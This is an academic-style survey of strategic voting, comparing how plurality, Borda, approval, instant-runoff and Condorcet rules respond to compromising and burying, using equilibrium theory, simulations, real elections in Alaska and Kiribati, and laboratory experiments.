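Models of repeated voting start from honest ballots and follow each change. Game theorists more often ask only whether the ballots form a Nash equilibrium, in which no single voter can gain by switching, and not how the group arrived at them. This condition rules out almost nothing in an election. *How Bad Is Selfish Voting?* (Brânzei, Caragiannis and colleagues, 2013) describes a plurality vote in which everybody backs an option that everybody hates. No voter can stop that option from winning by changing only her own ballot, so the ballots form an equilibrium.

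In the hundred-voter example, it is an equilibrium for everyone to vote for the same candidate, whether that is A, B or C. Honest voting is also an equilibrium, because C leads by five votes. Emery and Wilson, in *Iterated Regret Minimization in Voting Games*, describe the equilibria of such games as "hugely many". Judging whether strategic voting harms a group requires some reason to exclude the equilibria that no real group would reach.

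### Dominated votes and a preference for honesty

A vote is dominated if some other vote never gives the voter a worse result and sometimes gives her a better one. Under plurality, a vote for one's favourite dominates a vote for one's last choice. If voters avoid dominated votes, an option that everybody ranks last can't win.

Other bad equilibria survive the elimination of dominated votes. Suppose a hundred voters all rank four options in the same order, and all vote for the third-best. None of these votes is dominated, because each would be the best choice if the two worst options were tied for the lead. One remedy is to repeat the elimination. Once nobody votes for the worst option, voting for the third-best is dominated too, and after another round only votes for the shared favourite remain.

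Repetition is much less useful when voters disagree. In the hundred-voter example, it removes nothing after the first round, and any of A, B and C can still win. Bag, Sabourian and Winter (2005), in *Sequential Elimination vs. Instantaneous Voting*, note that repetition often has very little effect in voting games.

Another refinement assumes that people slightly prefer honesty, so anyone who can't affect the result votes for her favourite. This rules out any equilibrium in which dishonest votes produce a comfortable win. For instance, if all 60 of C's opponents voted for A, each of B's supporters would go back to B, because A could win without her vote.

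Honest voting remains an equilibrium, and C wins under it. Some equilibria in which every dishonest vote is pivotal also remain. Suppose ties go to the candidate whose letter comes first in the alphabet. If exactly five of B's supporters vote for A, then A and C have 40 votes each and A wins. B wins in the same way if exactly 15 of A's supporters vote for B. Each result requires exactly the right number of people to abandon their favourite, which seems unlikely unless somebody organises it.

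### Equilibria that no coalition can upset

A stricter condition, the strong Nash equilibrium, requires that no group of voters can change their votes together and all get a better result. Under plurality, only the Condorcet winner can win in such an equilibrium, apart from exact ties. If a majority prefers another option to the current winner, its members can all vote for that option and elect it. If everybody votes for the Condorcet winner, the voters who prefer any given rival are a minority and can't elect it. When there is no Condorcet winner, no strong Nash equilibrium exists, again apart from exact ties.

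In the hundred-voter example, B is therefore the only possible result. The guarantee is weaker under Borda, where there may be no coalition-proof equilibrium even when a Condorcet winner exists. Suppose 51 of 100 voters rank B first and 49 rank it last. However the 51 rank the other two candidates, the 49 can elect one of those two by all ranking that candidate first and B last.

Demeze and colleagues used this concept to count how many voters gain when a coalition-proof result differs from the result of honest voting. In large elections with three options, between half and two-thirds of voters gain under plurality and Borda. The upper limit holds under plurality because the honest winner is the favourite of at least a third of voters, who all lose. Under veto, between a third and all of the voters gain. These figures don't measure how much each voter gains or loses.

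The condition also assumes a lot of coordination among voters. In an example from the same paper, there are seven voters: three rank A over B over C, two rank B over C over A, and two rank C over B over A. Honest voting elects A. If B's two supporters switch to C, then C wins, and four of the seven are better off. But five of the seven prefer B to C. To elect B, A's three supporters would have to join forces with B's two supporters, who had just helped defeat A. Demeze and colleagues defend the assumption by pointing to societies in which leaders tell their followers how to vote, but it is less convincing elsewhere.

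### Myerson and Weber's voting equilibria

In *A Theory of Voting Equilibria*, Myerson and Weber (1993) assumed that voters share expectations about which races will be close, instead of assuming that they coordinate. In equilibrium, each voter casts her best ballot given those expectations, and the result is consistent with them. At least one such equilibrium always exists.

To value a ballot, a voter considers every pair of options, X and Y, and adds up

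(chance of a close race between X and Y) × (points for X − points for Y) × (utility of X − utility of Y).

Lehtinen's plurality formula is the special case in which the favoured option gets one point and the others get none. The point difference matters more under Borda. Suppose one of A's supporters values A at 10, B at 5 and C at 0, and thinks a close race between A and B is r times as likely as either of the other close races.

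| Borda ballot | A against B | A against C | B against C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C (honest) | r × 1 × 5 | 2 × 10 | 1 × 5 | 5r + 25 |
| A, C, B (burying B) | r × 2 × 5 | 1 × 10 | −1 × 5 | 10r + 5 |

She buries B if r is greater than 4.

In equilibrium, a voter's expectations must also match the result. As Myerson (1999) explains, if two options are both likely to lose, the weaker one is much less likely to be in a close race. Honest plurality voting is therefore not an equilibrium in the hundred-voter example. B would finish third, so a close race would most likely be between A and C, and B's supporters would vote for A instead.

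A then wins by 60 to 40, which confirms that B was not a serious contender. But if everybody had expected a race between B and C, B would have won by 60 to 40, and that would have confirmed their expectations too. C can win only if A and B tie for second place, say with 30 votes each, so that C's opponents can't tell which of the two to back. Myerson cites work by Gary Cox suggesting that such equilibria are unstable, because whichever of the two falls behind loses the rest of its support.

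| Condition on the equilibrium | Possible plurality winners among the hundred voters |
|---|---|
| None (plain Nash) | A, B, C |
| No dominated votes | A, B, C |
| Slight preference for honesty | C; A or B if one vote decides it |
| No coalition can gain | B |
| Expectations fit the result | A, B; C if A and B tie for second |

Shared expectations can still lead to a very bad outcome. If the hundred voters who agree about four options all expect a close race between the two worst, they will all vote for the better of those two, and they won't be able to tell from the result that they made a mistake. *An Experimental Study of Voting Rules and Polls in Three-Candidate Elections* (Forsythe, Myerson and colleagues, 1996) found that votes in laboratory elections usually fitted some strategic equilibrium, though the Condorcet loser occasionally won.

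### Eliminating one option at a time

Another approach is to change the voting rule rather than make stronger assumptions about voters. Bag and colleagues studied weakest link voting, in which each voter votes for one option, the option with the fewest votes drops out, and the group votes again until one is left. They proved that strategic voters will elect the Condorcet winner, if there is one, provided they avoid dominated votes in every round and base their votes only on which options remain.

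The proof works backwards from the last round, where a majority votes for the Condorcet winner against the other remaining option. In the round before, everyone knows that the Condorcet winner will win if it survives. A majority prefers it to whatever would win otherwise, and each member of that majority does best to vote for it. An option with a majority of the votes can't come last, so it survives. The same argument applies to each earlier round.

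In the hundred-voter example, honest voters would drop B first, and A would then beat C. Strategic voters foresee that B wins if either A or C drops out first, while A wins if B does. The first round is therefore a choice between A and B. C's 40 supporters prefer B to A, so they vote for B along with B's 25 supporters, and B wins.

This takes considerable foresight, since C's supporters have to abandon the option that leads on first choices. Some evidence suggests that voters adapt from round to round. In the vote to choose the 2012 Olympics host, Madrid got 32 votes in the second round and 31 in the third, even though a rival had dropped out in between. The press concluded that members had changed their minds, but Bag and colleagues point out that strategic voting with fixed preferences could have produced the same totals.

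The guarantee requires both repeated ballots and one-by-one elimination. It fails for instant-runoff voting, which uses a single ballot, and for a two-round runoff, which drops all but two options at once. It also fails if the process stops as soon as an option gets a majority.

Many single-round rules can also fail to elect the Condorcet winner when voters are strategic, including some that always elect it from honest ballots. If a majority ranks another option first, that option is the Condorcet winner according to the ballots, and no single voter can change the result. *Selecting the Condorcet Winner* reaches a similar conclusion about single-stage and multi-stage rules.

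When there is no Condorcet winner, one-by-one elimination still picks an option that beats each of the others directly or through a chain of head-to-head wins. *Multi-stage voting, sequential elimination and Condorcet consistency*, the published version of the work by Bag, Sabourian and Winter, extends these results to multi-round forms of all the standard rules except veto (called "negative voting" in the paper). Veto may be an exception because voters who want to save an option must first agree on which rival to reject.

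### The price of anarchy

Computer scientists use the price of anarchy to measure how much worse an equilibrium result can be than the best result. It is the quality of the best result divided by the quality of the equilibrium result, in the worst case. They had earlier applied it to traffic in which all drivers choose the best route for themselves.

Brânzei and colleagues applied the price of anarchy to voting. They measured an option's quality by the points it would get from honest ballots under the voting rule in use. Under plurality, this is the number of voters who rank it first. With plain Nash equilibria, the price of anarchy is unlimited, because an option that nobody ranks first can beat one that everybody ranks first.

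They therefore defined a dynamic price of anarchy, which considers only equilibria that repeated voting can reach from honest ballots. It is the largest possible value of

(honest points of the honest winner) ÷ (honest points of the equilibrium winner).

An additive version subtracts the two numbers instead of dividing them.

Under plurality, the equilibrium winner trails the honest winner by at most one first choice, because an option that starts further behind never catches up. With 100 voters and three options, the honest winner has at most about 1.03 times as many first choices as the equilibrium winner.

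Veto also loses at most one point with three options, but with four or more the ratio can grow at least in proportion to the number of options. The smallest case of Brânzei and colleagues' construction has 53 voters and four options. Only two voters rank the honest winner last. After voters change their votes 40 times in an especially unlucky order, the group settles on an option that 37 voters rank last.

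Borda does worst, because with four or more options the ratio can grow at least in proportion to the number of voters. Each voter can give an option only a limited number of points, so the eventual winner may have only a few points under voters' true preferences, however large the group is. This means that nearly everyone may rank the winner last.

### Why the rule's points are a poor measure of welfare

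These results measure welfare by each rule's own points, so strategic voting can never count as an improvement, which weakens their apparent support for plurality. In the original hundred-voter example, C stays the winner and the measure shows no loss, although C is the Condorcet loser. Replacing C with B would count as a loss of 15 votes. Brânzei and colleagues acknowledge that using points is perhaps the most debatable part of their model.

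*Strategic Behavior is Bliss* (Kavner and Xia, 2021) keeps the plurality rule but lets second and lower choices have any utilities, provided that each rank has the same utility for every voter and that a lower rank never has a higher utility. The reassuring result then no longer holds. The paper's worst-case construction, applied to 98 voters and three options, gives these preferences.

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
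|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | X | Z | Y |
| 33 | Y | X | Z |
| 15 | Z | X | Y |
| 17 | Z | Y | X |

X and Y tie with 33 votes each, and X wins the tie-break. Z's supporters then start switching, and Y wins in the end because most of them prefer Y to X. X and Y have the same number of first choices, so the group has lost nothing by Brânzei and colleagues' measure. But 48 voters rank Y last, compared with only 17 for X. If a first choice is worth 10, a second choice 5 and a last choice 0, total utility falls from 570 to 415, a drop of about 1.6 per voter.

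The loss per voter doesn't shrink as the group grows. With n voters and m options, Kavner and Xia prove that the worst total loss is at least

(utility of a second choice − utility of a last choice) × (n/m − 2),

and at most n times the utility of a first choice. It therefore grows in proportion to the number of voters.

### Random preferences and a gain of constant size

Such an unfortunate combination of preferences may be rare, so Kavner and Xia also calculated the average result when each voter is equally likely to hold any ranking. In this case, strategic voting raises the expected sum of utilities by an amount that stays roughly constant as the group grows, even if someone who wants the worst result controls the order in which people change their votes.

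The gain comes from near-ties between two options, whose probability shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. In a near-tie, the option that would win under honest voting loses only if more of the remaining voters prefer its rival. The typical gain in total utility from such a change grows in proportion to √n, so the average gain stays roughly constant as n grows. Near-ties among three or more options can produce losses, but they are too rare to matter on average in a large group.

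Kavner and Xia checked this by simulating 10 million four-option elections at each of ten group sizes, from 100 to 1,000 voters. On average, welfare rose, but only slightly, because in many elections nobody had any reason to switch.

If the total gain from strategic voting stays constant as the number of voters n grows, the expected gain per person shrinks in proportion to 1/n and is very small in a large group. For example, adding one point to the sum of utilities gives each person 0.01 points in a group of 100 and a millionth of a point in a city of a million.

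### How the sign depends on preferences

The gain also depends on the assumption that all rankings are equally likely. *Average-Case Analysis of Iterative Voting* replaces that assumption with a model of three options, X, Y and Z, in which X and Y have the same expected share of first choices, between a third and a half each. X's supporters all rank Y second, while Y's supporters all rank X last. Z's supporters are equally likely to prefer X or Y. Y is therefore better liked overall than X, so strategic voting helps when it replaces X with Y and hurts when it replaces Y with X.

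With a large, even number of voters, strategic voting lowers expected welfare if the share is above 0.4 and raises it if below. With an odd number, it always raises expected welfare. The expected change has a constant size except when the share is exactly 0.4.

The result depends on whether the number of voters is odd or even because of how Z's supporters divide. When the number of voters is even, an exact tie between X and Y leaves Z with an even number of supporters, who may split equally. X then still wins on the tie-break, and the group misses a gain. If Y instead leads by one vote, Z has an odd number of supporters, who cannot split equally. Harmful changes are therefore slightly more common than helpful ones.

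On the other hand, any change moves the group to the option that more of Z's supporters prefer, which raises welfare. If the share is above 0.4, Z has too few supporters for this gain to make up the difference. With an odd number of voters, the changes that an equal split prevents are the harmful ones.

So at a share of 0.45, adding one voter turns an expected loss into an expected gain. An effect this sensitive to the number of voters is a poor basis for choosing a voting rule. The paper also shows that if one option is clearly the most common first choice, the expected change shrinks exponentially as the group grows.

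### What worst-case and average-case results can support

If voters under plurality start out honest and then change their votes one at a time, the final winner will have at most one fewer first-choice supporter than the honest winner, whatever the voters' preferences are. Voters could still be much less satisfied with the result, because first choices may be a poor guide to welfare.

The bad worst cases for veto and Borda show that nobody can guarantee a good result under these rules for every set of preferences, but they don't show how often bad results occur. They still matter to a designer who must protect against rare disasters or who suspects that somebody will control the order of voting.

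Average-case results describe what to expect only in groups whose preferences resemble the assumed ones. *Average-Case Analysis of Iterative Voting* notes that researchers widely consider uniformly random preferences implausible, and its own model excludes two of the six possible rankings. Its theorem also holds only above some unspecified number of voters, so it may not apply to small groups, such as a committee of ten, where a single vote is most likely to matter.

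## Why ranking rules such as Borda's respond differently

Borda has a very high price of anarchy, meaning that strategic misreporting can, in the worst case, lead to much worse outcomes. Yet in Lehtinen's simulations, voters got better results under Borda when they misreported their preferences. Both findings are possible because a ranking lets voters push options down as well as up.

A plurality voter who compromises votes for an option that she likes better than the likely winner and that already has some support. If more people do this than necessary, that option just wins by more. Burying works differently because every Borda ballot is worth the same total number of points. A point taken from a rival has to go to another option, and a voter protecting her favourite will want to give it to one that seems unable to win. If many voters choose the same option for this, it may win with points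 from people who don't want it.

### Burying in the hundred-voter example

On honest Borda ballots, B wins. Some of A's 35 supporters could bury B by reporting A over C over B, which would move one point per ballot from B to C.

| A's supporters who bury B | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95 | 125 | 80 | B |
| 22 | 95 | 103 | 102 | B |
| 23 | 95 | 102 | 103 | C |
| 35 | 95 | 90 | 115 | C |

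A cannot win, no matter how many voters join in the burying. Its supporters already give it full points, and B and C share 205 points, so one of them always has at least 103. The buriers swap their second choice for their last choice, the Condorcet loser.

C's supporters would do no better by burying B. If 16 of them do so, A, the candidate they like least, beats B by 111 points to 109. If everyone in both camps buries B, A wins with 135 points, C gets 115, and B finishes last with 50.

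No group of voters can gain by misreporting in this Borda election. It would therefore rate as safe on measures that count opportunities to manipulate, but voters who misjudge their chances could still do a lot of damage by misreporting.

### A dark horse that everyone ranks last

A dark horse is a weakly supported option that wins because voters use it to push rivals down. In a separate example, 30 voters rank four options, which get 3, 2, 1 and 0 points from first place to last. Ten voters rank A over B over C over D, ten rank B over C over A over D, and ten rank C over A over B over D. Each group of ten can lower its rivals' scores by moving D up to second place.

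| Camps that bury | A | B | C | D | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 60 | 60 | 0 | Tie between A, B and C |
| A's | 60 | 50 | 50 | 20 | A |
| A's and B's | 50 | 50 | 40 | 40 | Tie between A and B |
| All three | 40 | 40 | 40 | 60 | D |

When all three camps bury, everybody gets their last choice. Most disputes over misreporting involve weighing some people's gains against others' losses, but here nobody gains. Barberà warned about this kind of inefficient result.

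A forum post, *5 general voting pathologies*, calls the dark horse the voting problem closest to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by cheating whatever the other does. This example is closer to a game of chicken. A camp gains by burying if at most one other camp does, but if both others bury, joining them elects D. The camp that holds back prevents D from winning but gives up its own candidate's chance.

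### Why voters may not see it coming

If all 30 voters bury, D leads by 20 points and no single voter can change the result, so the ballots form a Nash equilibrium. But if eight voters, spread across the camps, return to their honest rankings, D loses and all eight are better off.

The result also doesn't hold if voters have accurate expectations of the kind Myerson and Weber describe. Anyone who expected D to be in a close race would rank it last, and D would then get no points.

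Even voters with foresight may not vote honestly. Burying remains tempting while D seems unlikely to win, and if the voters who bury are spread evenly across the camps, D doesn't win until about 23 of the 30 do so. Voters who adjust to one another could stop just short of that number, where a small misjudgement would elect D.

They may also get little warning. D scores zero in both a poll of first choices and an honest Borda poll. Each burier adds only two points to D's total, and voters who plan to bury a rival candidate have reason to keep quiet, since that candidate's supporters could bury theirs in return.

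### How often each rule is open to burying and compromising

Green-Armytage estimated how often each kind of misreport could succeed under eight rules. For one of his data sets, he built artificial elections from the American National Election Studies, whose respondents rated politicians from 0 to 100 between 1968 and 2008.

To test for burying, he took everyone who preferred a particular rival to the honest winner, had them rank the winner last, and checked whether the rival then won. To test for compromising, he had them rank the rival first instead.

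| Rule | Burying works, 3 candidates (%) | Burying works, 6 candidates (%) | Compromising works, 3 candidates (%) | Compromising works, 6 candidates (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 0 | 0 | 29 | 70 |
| Two-round runoff | 0 | 0 | 2 | 14 |
| Instant-runoff | 0 | 0 | 2 | 14 |
| Minimax | 21 | 33 | 1 | 6 |
| Borda | 30 | 54 | 20 | 65 |
| Approval | 50 | 83 | 22 | 55 |
| Numerical rating | 45 | 87 | 22 | 64 |
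| Coombs | 65 | 98 | 0 | 0 |

Minimax picks the Condorcet winner if there is one, and otherwise the option whose worst head-to-head defeat has the fewest votes against it. Coombs works like instant-runoff, but drops the option that the most voters rank last.

Instant-runoff is immune to burying (ranking a rival lower than the voter truly does) because a ballot counts only for its highest remaining candidate. Moving a rival further down has no effect until the voter's own candidate has already lost. Borda is vulnerable both to burying and to compromising (ranking an acceptable candidate higher than the voter truly does, to stop a worse one from winning). With six candidates, compromising worked more often under Borda than burying did.

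The high figures for approval and numerical rating don't imply a similar risk of a dark horse winning. A voter who withdraws her approval from a rival doesn't have to give it to anyone else. In Green-Armytage's approval elections, honest voters approve every candidate they like more than average, so approving fewer counts as burying, even though most definitions would call that ballot sincere.

### Burying under Condorcet rules

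Compromising cannot defeat an honest Condorcet winner under a Condorcet rule. Voters who prefer another candidate already rank that candidate above the winner, so moving the candidate higher doesn't change the head-to-head result. Burying, however, can change the winner's result against a third candidate. In the hundred-voter example, 11 of A's supporters can create a cycle by ranking C above B, as in Dodgson's technique.

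The winner then depends on how the rule resolves the cycle. If it falls back on instant-runoff, B drops out first and A beats C, so the buriers get their favourite. Minimax still elects B at that point, but elects C once 21 of A's supporters bury B.

A dark horse can also win under Condorcet rules. When all 30 voters in the earlier example put D second, D beats each rival by 20 votes to 10 and becomes the Condorcet winner on the ballots, so every Condorcet rule elects it. Instant-runoff would eliminate D immediately because nobody ranks it first. *The DH3 "Dark Horse plus 3 rivals" pathology*, from a website that campaigns for numerical rating, says this problem is serious enough to "destroy" the rules affected.

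We can infer little from that judgement about how often it happens. In Green-Armytage's simulations, minimax was less vulnerable to burying than Borda in most settings, though not when he gave voters random preferences. *Condorcet Methods are Less Susceptible to Strategic Voting*, by Wang, Cuff and Kulkarni, also compares a Condorcet rule with Borda and plurality, and concludes that the Condorcet rule is less susceptible.

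### The same voters under two rules in Alaska

In August 2022, Alaska filled a seat in the US House of Representatives by instant-runoff voting. Mary Peltola had 75,756 first choices, Sarah Palin 59,010 and Nick Begich 53,834 (Fox and Bruyns, 2025, *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data*). Begich was eliminated and Peltola won, although Begich would have beaten either of the others head to head.

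Fox and Bruyns call this a compromise failure, because some voters could have got a better result by compromising. On the ballots, 34,155 people ranked Palin first, Begich second and Peltola last. If 2,589 of them had ranked Begich first, Palin would have been eliminated instead and Begich would have won.

Borda's rule would have elected Begich from the same ballots, if candidates left off a ballot share the remaining points equally. He would have had about 400,200 points to 375,500 for Peltola and 355,900 for Palin. But if 12,394 of those 34,155 Palin supporters had falsely ranked Begich below Peltola, Peltola would have won. Palin could not have won this way, however many of them did it.

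So a fairly small group could have got their second choice by compromising under instant-runoff, while a larger part of the same group would have got their last choice by burying under Borda. These calculations assume that the original ballots were honest.

### Letting people leave options unranked

Burying helps a dark horse less if voters can leave a rival off the ballot. Fox and Bruyns compare three ways of scoring such ballots. With three options, a complete ballot gives its first, second and third choices 3, 2 and 1 points. The table shows what happens in the hundred-voter example when some of A's supporters list only A.

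| Version of Borda | Points from a ballot listing only A | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated | A 3, B 0, C 0 | A wins once 16 supporters do this |
| Modified | A 1, B 0, C 0 | B wins however many do this |
| Averaged | A 3, B 1.5, C 1.5 | B wins however many do this |

The untreated version lets A's supporters hurt B without helping C, so they have no reason to bury B with a full ranking. But if most people list only their favourite, the election becomes a plurality vote. The other two versions remove the gain from listing only A in this example, but a voter who wants to put B as far behind A as possible may still rank C above B.

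Fox and Bruyns also recounted 421 American ranked-choice elections from 2004 to 2023 under five versions of Borda. Opportunities to gain by compromising or by shortening a ballot were more common under these versions than under instant-runoff.

### Kiribati's presidential nominations in 1991

The best-documented case of burying comes from the Pacific island state of Kiribati. Until 2002, its members of parliament used a form of Borda to choose which of them could stand for president. Each member ranked four candidates, who got 4, 3, 2 and 1 points, and the top four stood in a national plurality election. Reilly (2002), in *Social Choice in the South Seas*, gives the votes from 1991, when eight candidates sought nomination.

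| Candidate | First places | Second and third places | Fourth places | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teannaki (government's main candidate) | 16 | 1 | 11 | 78 |
| Teiwaki (allied group's main candidate) | 12 | 3 | 13 | 69 |
| Boanareke (government) | 0 | 27 | 0 | 68 |
| Tinga (allied group) | 0 | 24 | 4 | 63 |
| Tito (opposition leader) | 10 | 5 | 0 | 53 |
| Tentoa (leader of another group) | 3 | 0 | 10 | 22 |

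The government and its allies agreed to vote together and gave most of their second and third places to Boanareke and Tinga, who had no first places. This kept out Tito and Tentoa, two popular politicians who would have been nominated if only first places had counted. Boanareke and Tinga then went home and didn't campaign. They won about 12 per cent of the national vote between them, and Teannaki became president. Tito won the next presidential election, in 1994.

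The lopsided pattern is strong evidence of coordination, because honest rankings are unlikely to produce it. The case is weaker evidence against Borda itself, since the two groups had 28 of the 41 votes and could also have filled all four places if each member had named four candidates. Unlike D in the 30-voter example, the weak candidates advanced because the people ranking them wanted them to. The main losers were the excluded politicians and the voters who might have chosen one of them.

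The French Academy of Sciences used Borda's method for its elections around 1800. Later accounts say members learned to manipulate it, and that Borda replied that his scheme was intended only for honest men. Without the ballots, nobody can tell how much the manipulation changed the results.

### Nauru and extra candidates

Nauru has elected its parliament with a variant of Borda since 1971. A first place earns 1 point, a second place 1/2, a third place 1/3, and so on, and voters must rank every candidate. In the 30-voter example, D would get 15 points under this rule even if every voter put it second, while each rival would get about 15.8. But the rule doesn't always protect against burying. In the hundred-voter example, eight of A's supporters would be enough to elect C by burying B, because the race under honest voting is closer than it is under Borda.

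Reilly found no evidence of damaging strategic voting in Nauru's general elections, but also "precious little evidence for its absence, either". Roland Kun, a member of parliament there, has said factions run "buffer candidates" to reduce their rivals' scores.

Extra candidates can change a Borda result even when everybody votes honestly. Suppose 60 voters prefer X to Y and 40 prefer Y to X, so X wins a two-way race. If Y's party adds a second candidate whom all 100 voters rank just below Y, Y wins by 140 points to 120. Each of X's supporters still gives X one more point than Y, but each of Y's supporters now gives Y two more points than X.

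Green-Armytage simulated races with two candidates and five others who might enter. In about 6 per cent of cases under Borda, one of the five could get a result they preferred by entering and losing, compared with less than 1 per cent under plurality. But in simulated races with five candidates, a losing candidate could gain by withdrawing in 25 per cent of cases under plurality, compared with 1 per cent under Borda.

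### Is burying too risky to be common?

Reilly thinks manipulating a Borda count is practical in a small committee but unlikely in a mass election, where voters would need a great deal of information and coordination. *Dark horse plus 3 rivals*, a page on the voting-methods wiki Electowiki, adds that most people might refuse to risk electing someone terrible, because the harm would fall on everyone. It also notes that under some Condorcet rules it is hard to tell when burying will work.

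*DH3 utility calculation*, from the same campaigning website, replies that burying is safer when other voters are cautious. If few others are likely to bury, one more buried ballot is extremely unlikely to elect the dark horse. In its example, the dark horse wins only if 1,100 of 2,000 voters bury, and each buries with a probability of at most one in three. A voter can then safely ignore the danger and consider only whether burying might help her favourite.

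This reply explains why a voter who expects others to be honest may be tempted to bury, but the calculation assumes that people decide independently. In real elections, voters see the same polls and may follow the same party's advice, so many may start burying at once. This makes the dark horse more likely to win than the calculation implies, and gives a well-informed voter more reason not to bury.

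The cases from Kiribati, Nauru and the French Academy include no confirmed election in which burying accidentally elected someone whom nearly everyone opposed. The Kiribati case shows that organised politicians will bury when they know the numbers, but the politicians there also knew enough to avoid such an accident. The danger may be greatest in groups with several organised camps that can each instruct their own members but don't know the others' plans.

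### Comparing the rules

Compromising helps a Condorcet winner only if voters see that candidate as a serious contender. *Which voting systems yield Condorcet Winners under reasonable assumptions*, also from the campaigning website, simulated random elections with honest voters. When there was a Condorcet winner, that candidate finished in the top two under plurality 96 per cent of the time with three candidates, but only 64 per cent with nine. Strategic plurality voters who follow the polls would often pass over a Condorcet winner outside the top two.

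In the table, the usual direction of the effect means whether misreporting tends to help or hurt the honest Condorcet winner. For approval voting, the baseline is honest voters who approve more than just their favourite.

| Rule | Main misreport it invites | Usual direction | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Compromising | Helps, if the Condorcet winner is a contender | Voters unite behind the wrong candidate, or switch in opposite directions |
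| Approval | Withdrawing approval from a rival | Mixed; no points move to a dark horse | If everyone approves only a favourite, the result is the same as under plurality |
| Borda | Burying and compromising | Burying usually hurts; compromising is safer | Widespread burying elects a dark horse |
| Instant-runoff | Compromising, with fewer opportunities | Helps when an early elimination would remove the Condorcet winner | Too few voters see the need, as in Alaska |
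| Condorcet rules | Burying | Hurts or has no effect | Burying creates a cycle, or makes a dark horse the apparent Condorcet winner |

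## What people do in laboratory elections

Whether compromising or burying improves a result depends on what voters expect one another to do, and simulations have to assume those expectations. In studies of real elections, researchers rarely know how people would truly rank the options. Economists therefore also hold elections in laboratories, where they assign preferences to the participants and pay them according to who wins.

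In a typical experiment, the options have neutral labels such as colours, and each participant sees how much she will earn if each option wins. Someone who would get $1.60 from Orange, $1.20 from Green and 30 cents from Blue presumably ranks them in that order. The experimenters can therefore work out in advance which option would win if everyone voted honestly, see which ballots depart from the assigned preferences, and add up the payments to measure the group's welfare.

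### A majority split between two favourites

In a 1996 experiment, Forsythe and colleagues recreated the kind of election that led Borda to propose his rule. Each group had 14 voters, and everybody knew the payoffs.

| Voters | Orange wins | Green wins | Blue wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $1.60 | $1.20 | $0.30 |
| 4 | $1.20 | $1.60 | $0.30 |
| 6 | $0.60 | $0.60 | $1.90 |

Blue is the Condorcet loser, but it wins an honest plurality vote with six votes to four each for Orange and Green. C wins the hundred-voter example in a similar way, but A starts ten votes ahead of B there, which gives C's opponents a reason to choose A. Orange and Green start level, so Blue's opponents need another way to agree on a candidate.

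Each group held eight elections with the same members and payoffs. In half the sessions, a non-binding poll under the same rule came before each election. The table shows how often Blue won, with ties counted as fractions of a win.

| Rule | Honest voting (%) | Without polls (%) | With polls (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 100 | 26.0 | 19.8 |
| Approval | 100 if all approve one option, 0 if Blue's opponents approve two | 19.1 | 14.6 |
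| Borda | 0 | 9.7 | 11.1 |

Under plurality, misreporting removed 74 to 80 per cent of the wins Blue would have had with honest voting, but under Borda it gave Blue wins it would not otherwise have had. Borda looks safest only if one compares the results without this honest baseline. On honest Borda ballots, Blue gets 12 points and at least one rival gets 15 or more, so Blue could hardly win without points from opposing voters. On 14 to 19 per cent of their ballots, those voters buried their second choice by ranking Blue above it.

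Under plurality, polls helped Blue's opponents choose between Orange and Green. One of the two led the other in 44 of the 48 polls, and the leader then won or tied for first in 41 of those elections. Orange and Green were level in the other four polls, and Blue won three of the elections that followed and tied for first in the fourth.

Polls under Borda were much less informative because people misreported in them too. Blue's opponents buried more often when Blue had done badly in the previous poll or election, so Blue's supporters had reason to make Blue look weak in polls. Only 28 per cent of their poll ballots were honest, compared with 68 per cent under plurality. When a Borda poll had a single leader, that option won or tied the next election less than half the time.

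With only six sessions, these comparisons are uncertain. The difference between plurality and the other two rules was borderline significant, and the effect of polls was not significant. But *An Experiment on Coordination in Multi-Candidate Elections* (Forsythe, Myerson and colleagues, 1993), an earlier study with a similar electorate, found that polls significantly reduced the Condorcet loser's wins. With polls, the majority's two candidates often took turns winning. The winner was usually whichever majority candidate was listed first on the ballot, so even an arbitrary signal seems to help as long as everyone sees it.

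### A compromise that nobody ranks first

Orange and Green were equally good for the group, so its only task was to defeat Blue. In *The Problem of the Divided Majority*, Granic (2016) gave groups of seven voters a harder problem, in which one option was clearly best but was nobody's favourite. Payoffs were in points, which participants later exchanged for money.

| Voters | A wins | B wins | C wins | D wins |
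|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 40 | 60 | 80 |
| 3 | 40 | 100 | 60 | 80 |
| 2 | 60 | 40 | 100 | 80 |
| Group total | 440 | 460 | 500 | 560 |

Everyone ranks D second. D is the Condorcet winner and has the highest total, and honest Borda voting elects it. Honest plurality voting gives D no votes and elects B, the Condorcet loser.

The 336 participants again voted in series of eight elections. In some groups, voters knew everyone's payoffs, while in others each voter knew only her own payoffs and the past results. Welfare in the next table ranges from 0 if A always wins to 1 if D always wins.

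| Rule | Others' preferences | D wins (%) | B wins (%) | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Known | 54 | 35 | 0.63 |
| Plurality | Unknown | 9 | 47 | 0.36 |
| Approval | Known | 75 | 17 | 0.84 |
| Approval | Unknown | 62 | 24 | 0.73 |
| Borda | Known | 73 | 7 | 0.83 |
| Borda | Unknown | 72 | 9 | 0.83 |

Honest plurality voting would have scored 0.17, so misreporting raised welfare even when voters did not know one another's preferences, and raised it far more when they did. Honest Borda voting would have scored 1, so misreporting under Borda lowered welfare by about 0.17.

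Uninformed plurality voters had little chance of discovering D. Most of them started by voting honestly, and the results showed some support for A, B and C but hardly any for D. When A's and C's supporters later tried to unite against B, they mostly chose A or C. They cast only about a tenth of their votes for D, compared with more than half in the informed groups. Uniting behind A defeats B, the Condorcet loser, but lowers the group's total from 460 to 440.

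B's three supporters lost most from this ignorance. Under plurality, they averaged 82.6 points per election in the informed groups and 75.0 in the uninformed ones, while the other voters' averages barely changed. Helping the majority coordinate therefore mainly benefited B's supporters, the minority that the majority was trying to defeat, because D is a much better result for them than A or C.

Under approval and Borda, the ballots themselves showed D's support. Fewer than half of the Borda ballots were sincere. Between 19 and 25 per cent put the voter's favourite second, nearly always to move D to the top, and another 22 to 24 per cent buried a rival, in most cases by putting D last. Granic concludes that these misreports cancelled out overall, much like the counterbalancing in Lehtinen's simulations.

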